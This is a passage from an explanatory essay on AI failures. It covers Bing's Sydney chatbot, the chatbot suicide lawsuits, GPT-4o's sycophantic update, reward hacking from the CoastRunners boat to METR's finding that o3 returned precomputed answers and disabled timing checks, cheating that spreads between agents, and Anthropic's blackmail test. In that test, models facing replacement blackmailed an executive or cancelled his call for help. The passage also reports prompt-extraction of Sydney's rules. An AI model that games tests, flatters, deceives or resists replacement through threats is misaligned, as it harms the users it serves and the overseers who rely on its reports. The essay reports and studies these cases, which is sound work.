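Several lines of research on factuality, meaning whether a model's statements are true, addressed this failure. One is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model relevant passages before it answers. Retrieval would have helped Schwartz, but it does not eliminate hallucinations. Legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. A model can misread a real case, and if the search finds nothing, ordinary scoring still rewards a guess.

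Calibration research tries to match a model's confidence to its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that models' internal activity carries some information about whether their answers are accurate, so "without regard for the truth" is not quite fair. The difficulty is getting the model to use this information. Other researchers built factuality tests such as SimpleQA, though Kalai and colleagues quote a 2025 report that hallucination tests "have struggled to gain traction".

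Citation checking became a business. Charlotin offers a program that looks for invented references in legal documents, with paid plans for heavier users, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). In *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (June 2026), Hale relayed GPTZero's warning about the rise of invented citations. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text.

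Commercial demand helped this research because the mistakes often hurt the customer. COMPAS harmed defendants, but the courts were the customers, and Northpointe could tell them that it worked. A law firm that cites a nonexistent case pays the fine itself, so it will pay for a tool that prevents another. The mistake is also easy to prove, since one search shows that a case does not exist, while ProPublica needed thousands of records to show a disparity. An agent's false report of its own work is harder to check because there is no published record of what the agent did.

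## Bing's chatbot and the chatbot suicide lawsuits: failure in conversation, 2023–2026

In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI language model, to a small group of testers. Within two weeks the chatbot had urged a journalist to leave his wife and threatened a student who had published its instructions. These problems developed over the course of a conversation. Families later described a similar but far more serious pattern when they sued chatbot makers over the deaths of people who had talked to chatbots for months.

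### Two hours with Sydney

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. According to his *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), the chat began normally, and the chatbot declined to reveal its rules. Roose then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds hidden desires. He asked the chatbot to describe its own and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When he asked about extreme acts, it mentioned engineering a deadly virus, and a safety filter deleted the message.

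After about an hour, the chatbot wrote that its real name was Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name, and that it was in love with Roose. He replied that he was happily married. The chatbot answered that he and his wife did not love each other and had just had a "boring Valentine's Day dinner". When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice, then returned to the subject of love.

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student from Germany, got the chatbot to produce what looked like its list of rules, according to Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023). He posted the rules on Twitter, and the chatbot, which could search the web, later found out. His account, *Sydney (aka Bing) found out I tweeted her rules and is pissed*, quotes one of its replies: "My rules are more important than not harming you". Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to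 expose personal info* quotes another, which accused him and Kevin Liu of hacking it. The chatbot could only search and write, so it could not act on any of this.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had confessed its love, but that the length of the chat may have contributed. *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft's blog post about the first week, also attributed the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions. On 17 February the company limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. Microsoft explained in a second post that very long sessions could confuse the model, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The limit worked quickly but did not change the model, as with Google's block on the word "gorilla".

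Scott also said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Microsoft had been testing Sydney outside the lab, in India, since late 2020, and that a user had complained in November 2022. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive, had tweeted that the earlier tests produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type", though he may not have been told about the complaint.

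### A script or an aim

Observers offered two explanations for the chatbot's behaviour. It might be acting out a kind of story it had seen in its training text, or it might have developed goals of its own. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, compared the two in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* and thought the first was more likely.

The first explanation is that a language model continues whatever text it is given, and before each reply the program gives it the conversation so far. Roose's first question about a shadow self made a slightly dark answer likely. That answer then became part of the text, which made a darker one likely. After an hour the conversation read like a story about a trapped machine, and in such stories the machine often falls in love or turns on its makers. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*,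 compared the exchange to improvised theatre, where each performer builds on the last line. Before describing its shadow self, the chatbot wrote, "Please remember that this is not the real me," which also fits this explanation.

The second explanation appeared in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post called Bing's failures worse than ChatGPT's and raised the "scary hypothesis" that such behaviour is harder to remove from larger and more capable models.

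Starting a new conversation partly tests whether the model had a lasting aim of winning Roose's love or was following the text so far. If the aim was lasting, declarations of love should have turned up in other chats. Most short chats were uneventful, which favours the second explanation. The chatbot's return to love after the exchange about a rake is weaker evidence of a lasting aim than it seems, because the earlier declarations were still in the text. The threats are harder to explain this way, since Roose mentions other testers whom the chatbot threatened for trying to break its rules. A reaction that recurs with different users probably comes from the model's training or instructions, though it could still be a trait of the character the model was playing.

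In the comments on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had skipped reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give more answers like the highly rated ones. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce bizarre responses. If Gwern was right, Sydney showed what happens without RLHF and was no evidence that RLHF fails on larger models. Karnofsky expected more training to make the chatbot less weird, but warned that this might give false reassurance, since a model can stop writing strange things without anyone learning why it wrote them.

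By 2024 commenters were reporting similar personas in other chatbots. Those models had probably trained on web pages about Sydney, so they could have been copying the best-known example rather than showing a general tendency.

The script is the better explanation of Roose's conversation with the chatbot, but as Karnofsky noted, it is less comforting than it sounds. A model that plays a vengeful character in a chat window writes vengeful lines, and if it could send email, it might send email in that character too. One LessWrong commenter observed that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can disagree about whether the same incident is a warning or an easily patched bug.

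### The open letters of spring 2023

In *How to navigate the AI apocalypse as a sane person*, Hoel took Roose's transcript as a reason to panic about AI safety. On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter warned of digital minds that "not even their creators" could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and it eventually listed more than 31,000 signatures.

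The letter doesn't mention Bing. Its notes cite books and papers on advanced AI, most of them older than the chatbot, and the institute had worked on such risks since 2014. Sydney therefore didn't supply the argument, but it probably helped the argument find an audience, because readers had just seen a chatbot whose makers could not explain it. Murray (2023), writing for the University of California, recounted ChatGPT's release, then Sydney's line "You're married, but you love me," and then the letter.

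In May, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people in the field had signed a second, shorter appeal. It consisted of one sentence, which stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Microsoft had responded to Tay's misbehaviour in 2016 by apologising to the people the chatbot offended, whereas the head of OpenAI, the company behind Bing's model, was now warning that the technology might end humanity.

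Some researchers who study AI's present harms thought this was the wrong lesson. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on a 2021 paper cited in the pause letter replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and overlooked harms that companies were already causing. The Future of Life Institute denied neglecting those harms. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, lists discrimination and misinformation among the institute's concerns and mentions a news report about a person who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

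### Garcia v. Character Technologies

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), opens with Roose's conversation with Bing's chatbot and notes that he could have left it by closing the window. Leaving is harder for someone who has come to depend on a chatbot.

Character.AI is an app where users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with the company's founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. The complaint alleges that he became dependent on the app's characters over about ten months and withdrew from the rest of his life, that some of the conversations were sexual, and that the company had designed the characters to seem like real people without adequately protecting children. No court tested these allegations at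 a trial.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what its characters say. Google said it had not made or run the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Conway held that the app was a product for the purposes of claims about its design rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also wrote that she was not prepared, at that point, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

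Three years earlier, Raji and colleagues had noted that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. This case did not produce one either, because the company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The lawsuits were not necessarily the cause; the company blamed high development costs and had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company's own account, reports that the court approved rules for an auction on 4 November. In early December the company announced a winning bid of over $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. It said that the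 accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, not for the companionship that Character.AI sold. He died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Their complaint, which draws on his chat logs, alleges that over several months ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from confiding in his family, and discussed suicide with him instead of ending the conversation. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. The parents blame design choices, including a memory of past chats and a tendency to agree with the user, and say that OpenAI rushed the model's safety testing to beat a competitor.

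In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent and banned bypassing its safeguards. Suicide rarely has a single cause, so the point about his history deserves weight. The point about the terms is weaker, because a company that expects distressed teenagers to use its product can also expect some of them to ignore the terms.

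When the family sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. Even safeguards that don't weaken are more likely to fail at least once in a long chat than in a short one. If they handle each risky message correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that they handle five in a row correctly is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. For 300 risky messages, it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the safeguards also weaken during the chat, the chance is even lower.

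Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, filed three more suits in October 2026. Whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible was still an open question that November, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. By 1 December, the company faced 33 coordinated suits, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

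### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company wrote that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. The update came two weeks after Adam Raine's death and so had no part in it, though the lawsuit makes a similar complaint about an earlier version.

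OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. A made-up example shows how this can go wrong. A user describes a hopeless business plan. An honest reply scores 8 out of 10 on the older measures of quality and 3 on expected thumbs-up. A flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the new signal has weight w and the old measures have weight 1 − w, the totals are:

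honest: 8(1 − w) + 3w = 8 − 5w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering reply scores higher whenever w, the weight given to users' approval, is above 0.25. Developers can therefore produce a flattering chatbot without meaning to, by giving that approval slightly too much weight.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the updated model's sycophancy. Small trials with users went well, which is unsurprising, since users like flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

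Sydney argued with people and insulted them, and commenters on LessWrong remarked in 2023 on its "utter lack of sycophancy". Developers usually correct this behavior by training a chatbot on what people approve of, but too much of that training makes it flatter users.

### How many people are at risk

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. The company warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimate might change considerably.

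The figure shows that small failure rates matter. If the chatbot responded badly to 1% of these people, that would be 12,000 a week. It does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because people in distress talk to whatever is available late at night, and some of them may get good advice. Public records contain almost none of these conversations. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from February to April 2026 and put nine under chatbots, companions, and interpersonal or self-harm risks. One concerned a user who spent over 20 hours a week with a customised "AI boyfriend" and grieved when it lost track of their past conversations.

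### When every reply looks acceptable

A lonely student might talk every night to a chatbot that is patient and kind and always takes the student's side. After the student quarrels with a friend, the chatbot writes that the student deserves people who listen. After a few months, the student has stopped seeing friends. A reviewer who read only one of the replies might approve it. A test for hallucination would not flag it because nothing in it is false, and an audit like *Gender Shades* would not flag the chatbot because it treats every group alike. The harm, if there is any, comes from the combined effect of hundreds of replies and from the time with friends that they replaced.

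Not every lawsuit fits this picture, since some of the replies alleged in *Raine* would alarm anyone who read them alone. But in the suit that the Focal describes, a father blames dark philosophical discussions for the death of his 15-year-old son, and it would be hard to say at which sentence such a discussion becomes a defect.

The product may also be doing what its developer trained it to do. If a company rewards replies that people like, and people like agreement, a chatbot earns rewards by agreeing with a person in despair. An engineer could call this reward hacking, because approval was supposed to measure helpfulness. The families' lawyers say instead that the company wanted the chatbot to keep people talking, and it did. The difference matters in court because the lawyers' description suggests that the company acted deliberately rather than by mistake.

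### Measuring flattery and drift

Research on sycophancy is older than these lawsuits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in late 2022 that large models tend to repeat users' opinions back to them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, which helps explain how models learn sycophancy. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releasing a model.

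In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks how closely they stick to the role of a helpful assistant. Models drifted from that role most when users were emotionally vulnerable, as the people in the lawsuits were, or asked them to reflect on their own nature, as Roose had. Limiting how far the activity could move reduced the drift. The result supports the view of Sydney as a character and suggests that developers can measure when a model is drifting out of character.

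Tests of long conversations usually use a second model to play the user for many turns. These tests can catch safeguards that weaken by the hundredth message, but they can't easily show whether a real person becomes dependent over six months, because a simulated user has no real relationships to withdraw from.

Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended chats in November 2025, and OpenAI introduced parental controls and software that estimates a user's age. Like COMPAS, such software produces both false positives and false negatives. If 10 million of a chatbot's 100 million users are minors, and the software correctly classifies 90% of both minors and adults, it will restrict 9 million minors and 9 million adults, and leave 1 million minors with full access.

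In March 2026 Florida's governor directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The institute, which had asked the world three years earlier to stop training larger models, was now also helping a state find out how existing ones were affecting families.

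## The CoastRunners boat and the blackmail test: failures found in the laboratory, 2016–2026

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way around the track. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reported that the program still scored on average 20% more than human players. It called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a game but a sign of a general problem.

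The system's own developers reported this failure, which had hurt nobody, whereas outsiders had complained about Google Photos, COMPAS and ChatGPT's invented court cases.

### How a reward goes wrong

OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on the results. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. The researchers wanted the boat to win races, but CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. They assumed that a boat with a high score would be racing well.

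A made-up version of the game shows why it wasn't. Suppose each target is worth 10 points, the course has 20 targets, and the game lasts 100 seconds. In the lagoon, the boat can complete a circle in 10 seconds and hit three targets each time.

| Strategy | Targets hit | Points | Points with a 150-point bonus for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and hit every target | 20 | 200 | 350 |
| Race and ignore the targets | 0 | 0 | 150 |
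| Circle in the lagoon | 30 | 300 | 300 |

Without the bonus, circling is the best strategy, so a program that learns well will circle, which is called reward hacking. The bonus fixes the problem, but if somebody lengthens the game to 120 seconds, circling earns 360 points and the boat will probably go back to the lagoon. In a game of T seconds, the bonus has to exceed 3T − 200. The required bonus is easy to work out for a toy example but not for a task like running an office.

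Google DeepMind (2020) described the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps intended to make a task easier to learn. In CoastRunners, this reward changed which strategy was best.

OpenAI suggested letting programs imitate human players or learn from human feedback. Human feedback later became standard in chatbot training, but a model can also exploit people's approval, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed.

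### A research programme on accidents

Six months before OpenAI wrote about the boat, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed a research programme on failures of this kind. Dario Amodei, who was at Google when he co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the post about the boat. Much of the public debate at the time concerned superintelligent machines, a focus that Amodei and his colleagues thought could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions". They proposed studying accidents instead, cases where a designer had one objective in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results.

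The paper describes five problems using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns reward for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, but nobody has time to check every decision.
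- **Safe exploration:** it experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it takes habits it learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues argued that reward hacking has general causes beyond careless design. A robot can see only part of an office, for example, so its reward has to depend on what it sees rather than on whether the office is clean. A measure can also stop tracking success once a system is rewarded for increasing it. The amount of bleach a cleaning robot uses may normally indicate how much it has cleaned, but a robot rewarded for using bleach could pour it down the drain. They expected such problems to become more common as agents and their surroundings became more complex.

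It also called for experiments that would cause the problem on purpose. One idea was a "trip wire", a loophole that engineers deliberately leave open and monitor to see if an agent uses it. In 2017, Leike, Martic and colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple test environments for reward hacking, side effects and other problems.

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, one of Leike's co-authors at DeepMind, published a list of systems that had met their stated objective without doing what their designers wanted. It began with 30 examples and soon had 50. In one well-known case, a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that the human judging it thought it had grasped the ball. People shared their favourites on Twitter, and Krakovna thought the list had caught on partly because it was fun to read. The list was also useful in arguments about AI failure, because people who hear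 about one loophole tend to answer that the designers should close it, and 50 examples make that answer less convincing.

The AI Incident Database usually excludes errors confined to testing, but it lists the boat race as an incident and classifies the timing of the risk as "post-deployment".

### What the cleaning robot left out

Imaginary robots and video games may be poor guides to how real products fail. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases. Deborah Raji had also worked on the second *Gender Shades* audit and on *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*.

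For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two car crashes, Uber's in Tempe and a fatal 2016 Tesla Autopilot crash in Florida. Both cars had a safety mechanism that technically worked but that people neglected. Uber's managers rarely checked the camera footage of drivers, and the Tesla driver, who could take over at any moment, relied too much on the software. Raji and Dobbe overstate their case slightly when they call Uber's poor safety culture the official cause of the Tempe crash. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause.

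Their example of a side effect is a lawsuit over Netflix's release of customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations. The harm to privacy came from a company's decision, not an agent's actions. Their example for oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journals instead. The project ended without any doctor trusting the system enough to use it on patients.

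Raji and Dobbe object most to defining accidents from the developer's point of view. If an accident is a departure from what the designer intended, there was no COMPAS accident in Broward County, because the software did roughly what Northpointe meant it to do. The defendants had no part in setting its objective. This is a good argument against treating the five problems as a complete account of AI failure, but Amodei and colleagues did not present them as one, and said they strongly supported work on fairness, privacy and security.

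Raji and Dobbe did not test reward hacking, however, and on that problem the toy examples turned out to be a good guide.

### Models that know they are cheating

The program that steered the boat had no concept of a race, but in June 2025 METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported similar behaviour in models that could explain why it was wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, had asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast version of a small program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated. The code also disabled a step that the scoring software needed to measure the running time. The result looked correct and almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

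METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks, but over 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, where the model could read the whole scoring program. On one of those research tasks, it cheated in every run.

Telling o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR ran one task 20 times with each of five prompts. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat," 95% when METR asked it to use methods that the task's designer had probably intended, and 70% when METR said the work would help Alzheimer's researchers. None of the prompts solved the problem, but 20 runs each are too few to rank them, since a model that cheats 80% of the time could easily produce any of these results by chance.

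METR's tests did not reward o3 for anything, but METR thinks the model had learned to cheat during training, where automatic graders gave high scores to cheats that worked. METR considered the cheating fairly benign so far, because o3 described it openly and the resulting code usually failed in obvious ways. It worried more about the obvious remedy, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating also rewards it for cheating in ways the monitor misses. OpenAI had already seen this happen in an experiment.

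Newer models kept cheating, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews the evidence. Rogero wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. According to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks, using elaborate methods to extract the grading material from the testing software. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also seem to have been trying to find out how their test was scored.

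These are rates on particular tests, and some of the tests are unusually easy to exploit. Transluce studied transcripts of real coding sessions and found that nearly 2% contained severe cases of agents exaggerating their success or weakening checks on their work. Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often, but Rogero finds clearer evidence that they cheat in more sophisticated ways.

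In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to reward hack in training became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero's summary. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only the chats could have missed it.

One partial remedy is for developers to tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. A model that then cheats is following its instructions, so training does not also reward it for breaking them. Rogero notes that researchers don't fully understand why this works, and that the method has gaps.

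### Cheating that passes between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether such agents pick up cheating from their teammates, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test. For example, a test for a calculator might expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct calculator would fail this test, so one that passes probably contains a special exception for that sum. The instructions forbade such exceptions and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

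Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, which an automatic check had labeled "accepted" or "rejected". A third of these agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. The cause was a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents that saw this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not see it.

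Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose records contained only honest work.

Agents might copy a teammate's accepted cheat because the acceptance looks like permission or because the cheat shows them how to pass the test. Vaid separated these explanations by changing the label on the same cheat. A one-line note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission matters. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated themselves, which suggests that a working method can spread without approval.

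Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread. Warnings were also much less effective after an automatic check had accepted a cheat. In a smaller experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

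The effect on later work was mostly short-lived. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

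All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents also had mixed instructions, with one sentence forbidding special exceptions and another saying that passing code would be accepted, but instructions in real workplaces can be mixed too. A developer who tested gpt-5.6-luna on its own would have seen a 7% cheating rate and had little warning of what it would do in a team.

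### The blackmail test

The best-known elicited failure comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, which tested 16 models from several companies. Each model plays "Alex", an agent that reads and sends email for a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Its instructions give it the main goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that has the opposite goals. They also show that Johnson, who is married, is having an affair.

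The instructions never mentioned blackmail, but the researchers made other solutions look hopeless. The emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any successor would make the same decision. The researchers had also repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave.

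The researchers ran the test 100 times with each model. They then ran a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same priorities, leaving only the threat of replacement.

| Model | Blackmail rate: conflicting goal and threat | Blackmail rate: threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
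| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. The models seem to have had different reasons for blackmail. With no goal to defend, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to zero, which looks more like ruthless obedience than a wish to survive, while Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Johnson 86% of the time. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude's rate in the full scenario from 96% to 37%.

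In a separate test without a threat of replacement, every model sometimes leaked confidential blueprints to a company that claimed to share the model's goal. In another, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", the executive was trapped in a server room and the model could cancel the call for help. Seven of the ten models in that test cancelled it in more than half of their runs.

Because a model might behave differently if it recognises a test, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 in 500 further runs to consider first whether the situation was real. It classified the situation as a test in 64.8% of runs and as real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as a test. Anthropic concluded that artificial scenarios might underestimate the danger.

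That is possible, but the researchers did not choose which runs the model would call real. Whatever made the model take the emails seriously in some runs may also have made it more likely to act on them. Anthropic also cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

The press reported the highest numbers. Fortune (2025) described DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest blackmail rate, but it was the lowest only among the five models in Anthropic's opening chart, and seven other models had lower rates. VentureBeat wrote that the systems "didn't just malfunction" but "deliberately chose harmful actions". People could still find the blackmail funny, as they had the boat. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post about the study, Willison called it one of the "most entertaining details" in Anthropic's earlier report on Claude 4.

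### The dispute over contrived scenarios

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, criticised the blackmail test and similar work. They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues aims of its own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Funding for the field then collapsed.

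Summerfield and colleagues suspect that AI researchers also prompt the behaviour they report. The blackmail scenario blocked other solutions and put strong pressure on the model. They argue that it therefore shows that models can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in less contrived circumstances. Menacing cover stories can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model may waver between conflicting instructions whether they are about shutting itself down or about which dessert to recommend, but the wavering looks like a threat only in the shutdown case.

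Summerfield and colleagues also object to language such as Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They argue that a model can play many roles, like an actor, and that an actor who plays a convincing gangster may be harmless offstage. They accept that scheming could be a real risk but want better evidence, partly because many of the researchers studying it belong to a close community that already expects to find it.

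Anthropic had conceded much of this a month earlier. Its post said that it had forced models to choose between failure and harm, and that putting the affair so close to the threat might have encouraged them to use it by suggesting that it was there to be used. The company did not expect such situations to be common and knew of no case outside a test. It defended the forced choice as a way to steer misbehaviour into one category so that researchers could compare models, with the aim of giving an early warning.

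The critics are right that the test does not show how often models would attempt blackmail in real use. That depends on how often such a dilemma occurs as well as how often a model responds to it with blackmail, and the test measures only the response. If one working session in ten million contained a dilemma like Alex's, a model with a 96% blackmail rate would attempt blackmail about 96 times in a billion sessions. If the dilemma were a hundred times rarer, the model would attempt it about once.

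Their general complaint about missing controls is less fair to this study, which varied the threat and the goal separately and included a version with neither. The comparison with an actor is harder to judge. A real Kyle Johnson would receive the same email whether or not the model was acting, but the difference matters for predicting what a model will do. A model that is following a dramatic script should behave well in dull situations, while a model with a lasting aim might not, so testing models in many dull situations would help to tell them apart.

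### Evidence before harm

The boat illustrated an argument about future systems. Anthropic used the blackmail test as a reason for caution with models already in use, and advised companies not to give them both sensitive information and unsupervised power. Nobody was harmed, so the test result would be at most a hazard under the OECD's definitions. Volvo simulated variations of Elaine Herzberg's walk only after she had died, whereas a laboratory that provokes a failure is trying to find the dangerous scenario before anyone is hurt.

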